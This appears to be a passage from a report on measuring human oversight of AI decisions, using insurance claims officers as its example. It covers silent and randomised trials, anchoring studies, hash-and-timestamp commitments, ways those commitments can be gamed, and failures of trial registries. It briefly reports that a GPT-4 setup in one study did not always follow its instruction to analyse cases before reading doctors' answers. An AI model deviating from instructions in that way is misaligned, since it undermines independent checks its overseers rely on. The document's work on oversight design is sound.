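A silent trial is the medical version of the silent deployment that Wang and Baiocchi propose. The AI assesses patients as they arrive, and doctors make their decisions without seeing its answers.

A silent trial removes the main problem with the registry's first form, which asked doctors what they would do if a test were unavailable. In a silent trial, doctors decide without the test, and patients get the treatment their doctors choose. The doctors also have no reason to be careless, because the study gives them no later chance to revise. For the insurer, a silent trial would mean running the AI on every new claim for a month while officers decided the claims and customers received the officers' decisions.

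The researchers have to store the AI's answer at the time of the doctor's decision, along with the version of the software that produced it. If they run the AI later, the patient's file may contain facts that the doctor didn't have, such as a biopsy result or a letter from a specialist, which would give the AI an unfair advantage.

A silent trial can't show whether doctors do better with the AI than without it, because none of them sees its answers. As with refused claims, some outcomes also stay unknown. If the AI recommends a biopsy for a patient the doctor sent home, researchers may have to wait months to see whether the patient falls ill. Waiting is hard to justify if the AI's hidden answer suggests that a patient is in immediate danger. A trial can have a separate clinician review urgent alerts, but it must record the doctor's original decision before anyone contacts the doctor.

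Silent trials are also easiest before officers start using the AI, because hiding its answers later means taking away a tool they rely on. Wang and Baiocchi warn that by then, experience with the AI may have changed how officers decide without it.

### What a randomised control group adds

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to receive care with or without the AI. Staub and colleagues consider this the best design for measuring how a test changes care, because researchers observe what doctors do instead of relying on what doctors say they would have done.

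Gommers and colleagues (2026) used it to test AI in breast cancer screening, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, radiologists read the mammograms with help from AI. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the usual practice. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

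The 73.8% is a human baseline that the AI did not influence, because the radiologists in the control group never saw its answers. No one had to file a form or remember a decision. The baseline also comes from real screening, where decisions affected patients, and it includes the second radiologist Swedish women would have had without AI. This design provides stronger evidence than any of the others could on the general question of whether screening works better with AI.

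But it is an average. For a particular woman in the AI group, nobody knows what two radiologists without AI would have found. So the trial can't show how often the two methods would have disagreed, or which cancers only one of them would have caught.

The averages limit how many cancers one method could have found that the other missed. Suppose both methods had screened the same 1,000 women with cancer. AI-supported reading would have found 805 of the cancers and unaided reading 738. If those 805 included all 738 found by unaided reading, AI-supported reading would have found 67 extra cancers. At the other extreme, the two methods could have overlapped on as few as 543 cancers, since 805 + 738 − 1,000 = 543. AI-supported reading would then have found 262 cancers that unaided readers missed, and missed 195 that they found.

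Both extremes fit the trial's averages equally well, although the first involves no new missed cancers and the second involves 195. An insurer that randomly switched off its AI for some claims would have the same problem. It could learn that officers with the AI made fewer mistakes on average, but not whether the AI had caused some officers to refuse valid claims they would otherwise have paid. To find those claims, it would need a record of what an officer decided on the same file without the AI.

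## How recording a call first changes the final decision

An insurer could get such a record by asking its officers to write down their own decision on every claim before seeing the AI's, but this also changes how they work. Officers may study the file more closely than they would if they only had to confirm a refusal already on the screen. They may also feel committed to their first answer and defend it when the AI disagrees. Closer study should improve the final decision, but defending the first answer helps only if it was right.

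### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists study advice with a three-step procedure called the judge-advisor system, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as a classic framework in research on human and AI decisions. As in a one-session reading study, a person makes a judgment alone, receives advice, and then makes a final judgment. For numerical estimates, the usual measure of the advice's influence is

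weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer estimates repairs at $40,000, the AI estimates $60,000, and the officer settles on $45,000. The weight is ($45,000 − $40,000) / ($60,000 − $40,000) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The formula is the same as for hindsight bias, with the AI's answer in place of the truth.

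Nobody can calculate the weight without the initial estimate. An insurer that has only the AI's estimate of $60,000 and the officer's final estimate of $45,000 can't tell whether the officer started at $45,000 and ignored the AI (a weight of 0) or started at $30,000 and moved halfway to the AI's figure (a weight of 0.5). Asking the officer afterwards where they started would only produce another retrospective report.

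People who record their own answer before seeing advice usually move only part of the way toward that advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts about city management. When two AI systems advised them, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own initial forecast. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone and then saw an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, well short of the 76% they had been told to expect from the AI. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer.

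For yes-or-no decisions, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined when the initial call and the AI agree. Researchers therefore count how often people switch when they disagree with the AI, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that initial agreement provides no information about reliance. If the officer had already written "refuse", the insurer can't tell whether the AI's refusal would have influenced them.

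### An experiment with veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested what happens when experts must record a judgment before seeing an AI's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's answers, and could then revise it. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as correct.

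| | Saw the AI at once | Recorded a reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding they reported and the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
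| X-rays on which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who first recorded a reading agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two-point difference in overall agreement looks small because the AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings, and everyone agreed that most of the rest were absent. The two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same (91% and 90%).

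The AI's display provides better evidence of anchoring. A red triangle appeared beside any finding that the AI rated at 60% confidence or higher. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who recorded their own reading first reported 25% and 40%. Both groups judged the same X-rays, so differences between the findings can't explain why the first group's jump was larger. The effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

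Radiologists who recorded a reading first rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also sought a colleague's opinion less often when they disagreed with the AI. For critical findings that they reported and the AI had not flagged, they did so 9% of the time, compared with 22% for radiologists who hadn't recorded a reading first. Writing an answer down may have made them consider the matter settled.

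These results are uncertain because one group had only eight people and the other eleven. The figures for second opinions have standard errors of three to seven points, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Average times were 191 and 189 seconds, but individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real delay. The radiologists also had no clinical notes and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

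### Later experiments on who goes first

Later work has not settled whether people should answer before seeing the AI's answer. For *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people recruited online to predict from grades and background data which university students would drop out. Everyone judged the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about four of them. The odds of accepting its wrong answers were about 1.6 times as high for people who had to answer first as for those who didn't, which is the opposite of the earlier finding.

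These participants changed their answer in about 35% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 5% for the radiologists. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's view, though they didn't test this explanation. Their result depends on only four wrong answers, and participants had nothing at stake. Spillner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which answering first made people less likely to accept wrong advice. An insurer can't assume that recording a first call will make its officers either more or less resistant to the AI's mistakes.

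Whether doctors consulted an AI before or after giving their own answer made little difference to their overall performance in a randomised trial. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% on average, against 82% for those who answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, though, doctors who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. They also took less time per case (631 seconds against 688), but that difference was significant only when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

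The doctors' first answers were also the trial's human baseline, with an average score of 75%. But the AI's answers may not have been independent of the doctors', because the doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it appears from the transcripts that it did not always do so. An insurer should therefore store the AI's decision before its software shows the AI the officer's call; otherwise the two may agree because the AI followed the officer.

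### When the AI shares a person's mistake

A first call can also make people more confident in a wrong answer if the AI makes the same mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's help.

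The researchers looked at cases where the expert had been wrong both alone and with the AI. When the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, the researchers' statistical model gave the AI's answer a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.25. When the AI was more than 15 points away, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's answer and 0.47 for the expert's. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24).

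Rosbach and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The pattern fits, but they selected cases partly by whether the final estimate was wrong, which can itself create such a pattern. It is also hard to separate the weights of the two estimates when they are close together. Because every expert estimated alone first, the experiment can't show whether recording an estimate strengthened the bias.

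They also used a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This variant always lies between 0 and 1, which makes averages easier to interpret, but it ignores whether someone moved toward the AI's estimate or away from it. If an officer moves from $40,000 to $30,000 after seeing an AI estimate of $60,000, the variant gives 0.25, as if the officer had partly followed the AI. The ordinary formula gives −0.5. Measured with the variant, experts' average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 when they had a ten-second timer, so an insurer that hurries its officers may get final decisions closer to the AI's.

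### Abandoning a correct first judgment

People can also give up a correct first call. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which members of the public judged from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. One group judged each case and then saw the AI's assessment, which they could confirm or modify. The other group saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment.

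In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who gave their own judgment afterwards. But once the first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43% of them still gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's answer, while 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

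The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Judging first again produced better independent judgments when the AI was wrong. But after seeing the AI, 31% of those who had judged first were right on all three cases it got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

Recording a call first therefore preserved correct judgments that people went on to abandon. If the insurer's system had kept only the final decision, its records would not have shown that the officer had been right at first. Agudo and colleagues modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. They cite a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. Without independent calls, nobody can tell how much of that agreement is due to the system's influence.

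### The hybrid confirmation tree

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version of this idea, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI help, and the majority answer is used.

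If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the tree's accuracy is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The three terms are the probabilities that the first person and the AI are both right, that only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and that only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With h = 0.80 and a = 0.85, the total is 0.680 + 0.096 + 0.136 = 0.912, which is higher than the accuracy of either alone. The first person and the AI would disagree on 29% of cases, so the tree would need an average of 1.29 human calls per case.

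Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, not with people working in sequence. They combined unaided answers in every possible pair and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

| Task | Estimated gain over AI advice, in points (95% interval) | Human calls per case |
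|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 1.49 |
| Rearrest predictions | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 1.38 |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 1.33 |
| News headlines | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 1.20 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 1.22 |
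| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 1.25 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 1.30 |

The interval includes zero in four of the ten datasets. The tree also uses 20% to 49% more human calls than ordinary AI advice, and the comparison doesn't show what the same extra staff could have achieved in other ways. The tree did worse than AI advice when the second person was a poor performer.

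Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who received AI advice switched to the right answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person reached it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people with AI advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person supported it only 47% of the time, probably because some cases mislead both people and AI systems. Over all the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 percentage points less accurate than people alone.

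The tree's overall advantage therefore depends on the AI being right most of the time, as it was in 77% of these cases. An insurer that employs officers mainly to catch the AI's wrong refusals could find the tree a poor choice, even if total accuracy rose. The insurer would also miss every claim on which the officer and the AI made the same mistake, because no one would look at those again.

The tree is much better for measurement, though. Every case comes with an independent call because the procedure requires one, and the officer's call has real consequences. The insurer could read the disagreement rate directly from its records.

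### Getting a baseline without changing the decision

If an insurer normally shows officers the AI's answer at once, having them record a call first gives it a clean baseline for that claim, but the final decision is no longer typical of normal use. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 100 claims. Officers who record a call first would approve 50 of them, and would still approve 40 after seeing the AI's answers. Officers who see the answers at once might approve only 30. The insurer would then overstate its protection against wrong refusals if it reported 40.

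| Arrangement | Who makes the independent call? | Are final decisions typical of normal use? |
|---|---|---|
| A first call on every claim | The deciding officer | Only if first calls become the normal procedure |
| A first call on a random subset | The deciding officer, on those claims | Yes, on the other claims |
| A parallel call by someone else | A different officer | Yes |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | The first officer | Only if the tree becomes the normal procedure |

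Spillner and colleagues recommend asking people for a first answer when studying how they work with an AI, and showing them the AI's output immediately in later use. This keeps the extra step out of daily work, but the baseline becomes outdated as the AI, the officers and the claims change.

The insurer can keep measuring what officers would decide alone by asking for a first call on a random subset of claims, while still seeing how they decide in normal use on the rest. It can also compare final decisions between the two groups to estimate how the request itself affects them. If officers end up agreeing with the AI on 85% of the claims with a first call and 91% of the others, the request may have reduced agreement by six percentage points, though with only 100 first calls a gap of that size could easily be chance. The method assumes that officers treat the remaining claims as they would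 if no first calls were requested, but an officer who has to commit to an answer on one claim in ten may start reading all of them more carefully.

If a different officer makes the call, the deciding officer's work doesn't change. The second officer sees the same file without the AI's answer, and their call doesn't affect the customer. The insurer can then estimate how often someone on its staff would have caught the AI's mistakes, but not whether the deciding officer would have caught a particular one. Some disagreement will be ordinary variation between people, like the differences in payouts among claims adjusters. To measure that variation, the insurer can have two officers judge some of the same claims independently. If they disagree with each other on 15% of claims and with the AI on 18%, most of the apparent difference between human and AI may be ordinary variation between officers.

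## Proving when a call was made

Suppose the insurer's database shows an earlier date for an officer's call on the water-damage claim than for the AI's refusal. Whoever runs the database can change that date, so a regulator has no particular reason to believe it. The officer may want proof too, in case a manager edits the entry later.

A hash commitment, the short published code that can also protect forecasts, can provide that proof. For each claim, the procedure has six steps:

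1. The officer enters the call in a fixed format that includes the claim number and the officer's own number, such as "claim 48213; officer 0172; approve".
2. The software adds a long random string and saves the complete record.
3. The software computes the hash, which is the short code.
4. It sends only the hash to an outside service that dates it, or to a public log that accepts new entries but no changes.
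5. When proof of the date has come back, the software shows the officer the AI's answer.
6. Months later, the insurer reveals the record with its random string. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the dated one.

If the software shows the AI's answer before step 5, the procedure may reliably date the call without showing that the overseer made it before seeing that answer.

### Hashes and random strings

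A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Its code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one, and trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. An officer therefore can't prepare an "approve" record and a "refuse" record with the same code and choose between them later.

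Even a tiny change to the record alters its hash, so the format has to stay fixed. If the software saves "approve" and later exports it as "Approve", the check fails even though nobody has cheated. The record should also contain a hash of the claim file as the officer saw it. Otherwise someone could object that the officer judged an early version that lacked the plumber's report.

Without the random string, the hash would not hide the officer's call. If the record is just the word "approve" or "refuse", anyone who sees the published hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding the claim number and officer number doesn't help, because colleagues know them and would still have only two possible records to test. If officers also gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, there would be 202 possible records, which a laptop could test almost instantly.

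With a random string r, the insurer publishes

commitment = H(claim number, officer number, call, r)

where H is the hash function. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

Calls need to stay hidden for a while because a second officer who read the first one's call would no longer be judging independently, and a vendor who read the calls could adjust the AI's answers to match. Each record needs its own random string. When the insurer reveals a record, its string becomes public, and anyone could then use it to work out the calls in other records with the same string. The insurer also has to keep the strings safe, since nobody can check a record without its string.

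### The timestamp standard

The usual way to date a hash is to use RFC 3161, an internet standard set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). The insurer's software sends a hash to a service called a time-stamping authority. The service adds the time and a unique serial number, then signs the result with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. This signed reply is called the timestamp token.

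The service never sees the officer's call. Under the standard, it may check the length of the hash but must not examine it in any other way, and it must not name the requester in the token. A token is therefore evidence that some record existed by a certain time, but not of who wrote the record. The record itself has to include the officer's number, and even then a colleague could have typed it. Officers could address this by signing their records with their own keys before the software computes the hash.

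The standard also requires the insurer's software to check each reply before relying on it. The token must contain the right hash and a valid signature. If the software sent a random number with its request, the reply must include the same number, which prevents someone from passing off an old reply as a new one.

By default, two tokens establish an order only if the gap between their times is larger than their combined error. Suppose the officer's call has a token from 14:03:10, the release of the AI's answer has one from 14:03:11, and each time is accurate to within a second. The gap is one second and the combined error is two, so the tokens don't prove that the call came first. The insurer can avoid this problem by copying the officer's token into the release record before getting that record stamped. A record that contains the token must be newer than the token, regardless of clock error.

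The service itself may be dishonest or careless. Adams and colleagues allow an organisation to run its own service for internal use, but an insurer that did this would again control the clock. Someone who steals a service's key can also sign tokens with false dates, which casts doubt on every token made with that key. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two services, or keeping an audit trail of all tokens to help tell real ones from backdated ones.

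Signatures and hash functions also become less secure with age. Adams and colleagues used MD5 and SHA-1 as examples of hash functions in 2001, and researchers have since produced pairs of different files with the same hash for each function. Adams and colleagues recommend timestamping old tokens again before their signatures become unreliable, so that a newer signature protects them.

The weaknesses that AI models found in current cryptography in late 2026 may make this urgent for some signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) named no algorithms, but *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the flaw is in elliptic curve cryptography, a common basis for signatures. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the US National Security Agency's list of algorithms to look for, which includes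 several kinds of signature but no hash function.

### Public logs

An append-only log dates records without relying on a single signature. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry changes all the hashes that follow. People who kept a copy of the latest hash would notice the change. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta patented an early system of linked timestamps in 1992, and their patents appear in the timestamp standard.

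An insurer with 1,000 calls a day can cover them all with one log entry. Its software can hash the commitments in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains for the whole day. To show later that a particular call was in that day's batch, the insurer has to supply only about ten other hashes. But the timestamp applies to the finished batch, so the software would have to hold back the AI's answers until the end of the day. If officers need those answers within minutes, each call needs its own timestamp.

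The operator of a log could show one version to a regulator and a different one to a customer. Outsiders can detect this only if they keep copies of the log's published hashes and compare them.

### Committing to both answers

An officer can defeat the procedure without breaking the cryptography. On the water-damage claim, the officer makes one record with "approve" and another with "refuse", each with its own random string, and gets both hashes dated. When the appeal succeeds, the officer reveals "approve" and never mentions the other record. The hash matches and the date is real, so an officer who did this on every claim would appear to be right every time.

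The timestamp service can't prevent this, because it has no access to the records' contents and its tokens don't include the requester's name. The officer could also use a different service for each record.

Leaving some records unopened can also inflate apparent accuracy. Suppose an officer commits to one call on each of 100 claims and gets 60 right. If the officer reveals those 60 and only 10 of the 40 mistakes, their apparent accuracy is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

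The remedy is to publish a numbered list of cases before anyone judges them, with exactly one place for each case in one named log. The insurer then counts the empty places and the unopened records. In the example, 30 of the 100 records would still be closed, so a reader could see that the officer's true accuracy was between 60% and 90%. Counting unopened records as wrong would remove the incentive to hide mistakes, but it would be harsh on an officer whose random string the software had lost.

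Officers also make slips, such as pressing "refuse" when they meant "approve". The rules can let an officer file a correction until the software releases the AI's answer, as long as the correction refers to the original entry and the log keeps both. Only the last valid entry before the release counts.

The insurer should lock the AI's decision in the same way. Otherwise, it could read the officers' calls, run a newer version of the AI, and present the improved answers as the ones from spring.

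### What a date leaves open

A timestamp can prove that a call existed before the software released the AI's answer, but it can't rule out that the officer already knew that answer. A colleague might have mentioned it, or the insurer might keep a separate queue for claims its AI refuses, so the officer would know the answer before opening the file.

The officer could also have asked another AI. Pasting a claim into a public chatbot takes seconds, and the resulting "approve" gets the same kind of hash and date as a call the officer made alone. The date isn't evidence that the officer tried, either, because someone who presses "refuse" 50 times without opening a file still produces 50 valid commitments.

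Use of another AI can make the human baseline look more like the insurer's AI than it is. Suppose officers working alone would disagree with the AI on 20% of claims, but on 30% of claims they copy a chatbot that disagrees with it only 5% of the time. If the two kinds of claims are otherwise alike, the measured disagreement rate is

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%.

The insurer would understate the disagreement by almost a quarter, although every record passed its check.

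### Covert AI use in paid studies

Studies of paid online workers suggest this risk is real. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that classified the text as human or AI-written, they estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model. The study was small, and language models make summarising unusually easy.

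A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when they had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. So a rule against AI helps, but an insurer shouldn't assume that everyone follows it.

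In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants on a recruitment site for social science studies whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. Some of the others may have used one but not wanted to admit it.

Researchers can't count on ordinary attention checks to catch AI answers either. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to fill in surveys, and it passed 99.8% of such checks. This result doesn't show how many participants use such agents.

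These figures come from early tools and from tasks that mostly involved writing, so they may be too low or too high for people judging claims today. Unlike anonymous online workers, claims officers have jobs to lose, and many insurers forbid staff to paste customers' details into outside software. But a click on "approve" leaves no text for a classifier to examine, so covert use would be harder to detect.

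### Partial checks

An insurer can use access logs, which record who opened which file and when, to check whether an officer's account displayed the AI's answer before the call. The logs can also show that an officer spent four seconds on a 30-page file. They don't show whether the officer learned the AI's answer from a colleague or a photo of the screen. The insurer also needs to date the logs, since it could edit them as easily as the calls.

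As a stronger safeguard, officers could make their independent calls on a separate computer with no internet connection and no access to the AI's decisions. This would prevent casual use of a chatbot, though an officer could still secretly use one on a phone. The computer should have copies of the repair prices, policy wording and other non-AI material that officers usually look up online.

The strictest and most expensive check is to have someone watch the officer work. The insurer could supervise a random sample of calls and compare them with the rest. If officers disagreed with the AI on 20% of supervised claims and 14% of the others, they might be secretly using AI when unsupervised. But they might also read files more carefully when someone is watching, so the gap wouldn't prove cheating.

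To check whether officers are trying, the insurer can mix in a few claims with clear answers, or show an officer the same claim twice some weeks apart. An officer who clicked at random would get many of the clear claims wrong and judge the repeated ones inconsistently. These checks would not catch an officer who used a competent chatbot, since that officer would do well on both.

### How registries fail

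Researchers have used public registries for decades to lock study plans, and problems have occurred even when the dates were reliable. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before the first patient enrols and to name its primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment.

Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked 323 published trials. Only 45.5% had registered a clearly stated primary outcome before they ended. About 28% had no registration that the team could find, and about 14% had registered only after the trial was over, which is like an insurance officer filing a call after the appeal.

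The team then found that in 31% of the 147 trials with adequate registrations, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The team could judge the effect of the switch in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. Any reader could have seen these discrepancies by opening the registry, but the journals had published the papers anyway.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. They found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. They sent a letter for each, but the journals published only 23.

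Psychology has had similar trouble. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 300 preregistrations with the papers that followed. The papers had earned a badge or a prize for preregistering, yet the team found inconsistencies in basics such as how researchers measured their variables, collected their data and chose their statistical model. Researchers can have good reasons to change a plan, but they should disclose and explain the change, and often they did not.

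In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 16 newly discovered effects had replicated well, and they credited rigorous practices such as large samples and preregistration. They wrote that they had preregistered all their confirmatory analyses. Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, replied that they had not preregistered the analysis behind the paper's main claim.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes for a statistics blog, followed the paper's link to look for the plan and found two documents from 2018 and 2019, but neither appeared to describe the main analysis. The critics also pointed out that the paper counted successful replications in an unusual way, so it mattered when the team had chosen that method. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because of the missing preregistration.

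No one doubted the dates on those two documents. The problem was that the documents described other analyses, which checking a hash or timestamp would not have revealed. Hullman suggests that reviewers may not have looked because the authors included well-known advocates of preregistration, such as Brian Nosek. An insurer could make the same mistake by announcing that its officers had locked their calls when they had locked approvals and refusals but the published comparison used payout amounts.

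Researchers can also game a registry before they register anything. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, calls this "pre-hacking" and argues that even perfect preregistration leaves researchers with the same incentives to produce publishable results. An insurer that wanted a flattering comparison could quietly test its AI on four types of claim, find that it beat the officers on storm damage, and register a study of storm damage only. The result might be correct for storm damage and still mislead readers about claims in general.

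### Evidence that registration helps

Some comparisons suggest that registration makes a large difference. The Koestler Parapsychology Unit opened a registry in 2012 for studies of supposed psychic abilities, and researchers have since submitted almost a hundred. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) compared the registered studies with unregistered ones that journals published in the same period. Only 16% of the registered studies had significant results, compared with 46.6% of the unregistered ones.

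Parapsychology is an interesting test because most scientists doubt there is anything to find. If psychic abilities don't exist and each study runs one planned test at the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of studies should be significant by chance. The rate was about nine times that in the unregistered studies and still about three times that in the registered ones.

Researchers chose whether to register, so the gap doesn't prove that registration reduced the number of false findings. More careful or sceptical researchers may have been more likely to register, and they might have found fewer effects anyway. The unregistered group also consisted of published studies. If journals prefer significant results, unregistered studies that found nothing would be missing from the comparison, while some registered ones could still be included.

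*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a similar pattern in large US trials on heart disease. A significant benefit appeared in 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 but only 2 of 25 published afterwards, about when public registration began. Here the alternative explanation is that ordinary care improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better.

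Van den Akker and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison by matching 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. They found no clear difference in how often results were significant or in effect sizes. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 participants compared with 537. Matching can't remove every difference between researchers who preregister and those who don't, and the estimate for significant results was too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction.

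A convincing test would randomly assign researchers to preregister or not. The evidence so far concerns whether registration changes what researchers do and publish, which is harder than keeping a record intact. A locked call needs only an intact record, even if Blank and colleagues' null result for preregistration also holds for overseers.

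## Choosing the cases and calculating the comparison

Even a reliably dated call can mislead if someone chose the claim to suit the result. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month can't ask for an independent call on every one. If officers choose which claims to judge, they will probably avoid the 200-page files. If a manager chooses after seeing the AI's decisions, the manager can pick claims where the AI looks good. Random selection prevents both problems if it happens at the right moment:

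1. The AI decides all the claims, and the software locks its decisions.
2. The software draws some of the claims at random.
3. An officer judges each drawn claim without seeing the AI's answer, and locks the call.
4. The software compares the two decisions.

If the sample were drawn before the AI had finished its work, the vendor could find out which claims would be audited and run a slower, better version of its model on them. If it were drawn after officers had opened the files, they might already know the AI's answers, and someone could quietly drop awkward claims from the sample.

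Nobody should be able to predict the draw or repeat it until they like the result. One way to ensure this is to use a random number that an outside body publishes after the software has locked the AI's decisions. The software adds this number to each claim number, computes the SHA-256 hash, and draws every claim whose hash begins with 0. The first character has 16 possible values, so this selects about one claim in 16. Anyone can check the draw later.

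Because the AI's answer is missing, the officer who makes the independent call will still know that the claim is in the sample and may take more care than usual. If the deciding officer leaves that call to a colleague, the deciding officer needn't know that the claim was sampled.

The insurer may want extra refusals in the sample, since wrong refusals hurt customers. Suppose the AI refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and the insurer draws 500 refusals and 500 approvals. Officers disagree with 30% of the refusals and 5% of the approvals. A simple count gives 175 disagreements in 1,000 claims, or 17.5%. But refusals make up only a fifth of all claims, so the disagreement rate for the whole month is

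0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Such a draw also lets an officer who knows the rule work out that the AI refused half of the sampled claims, when it normally refuses a fifth.

### Counterfactual oversight

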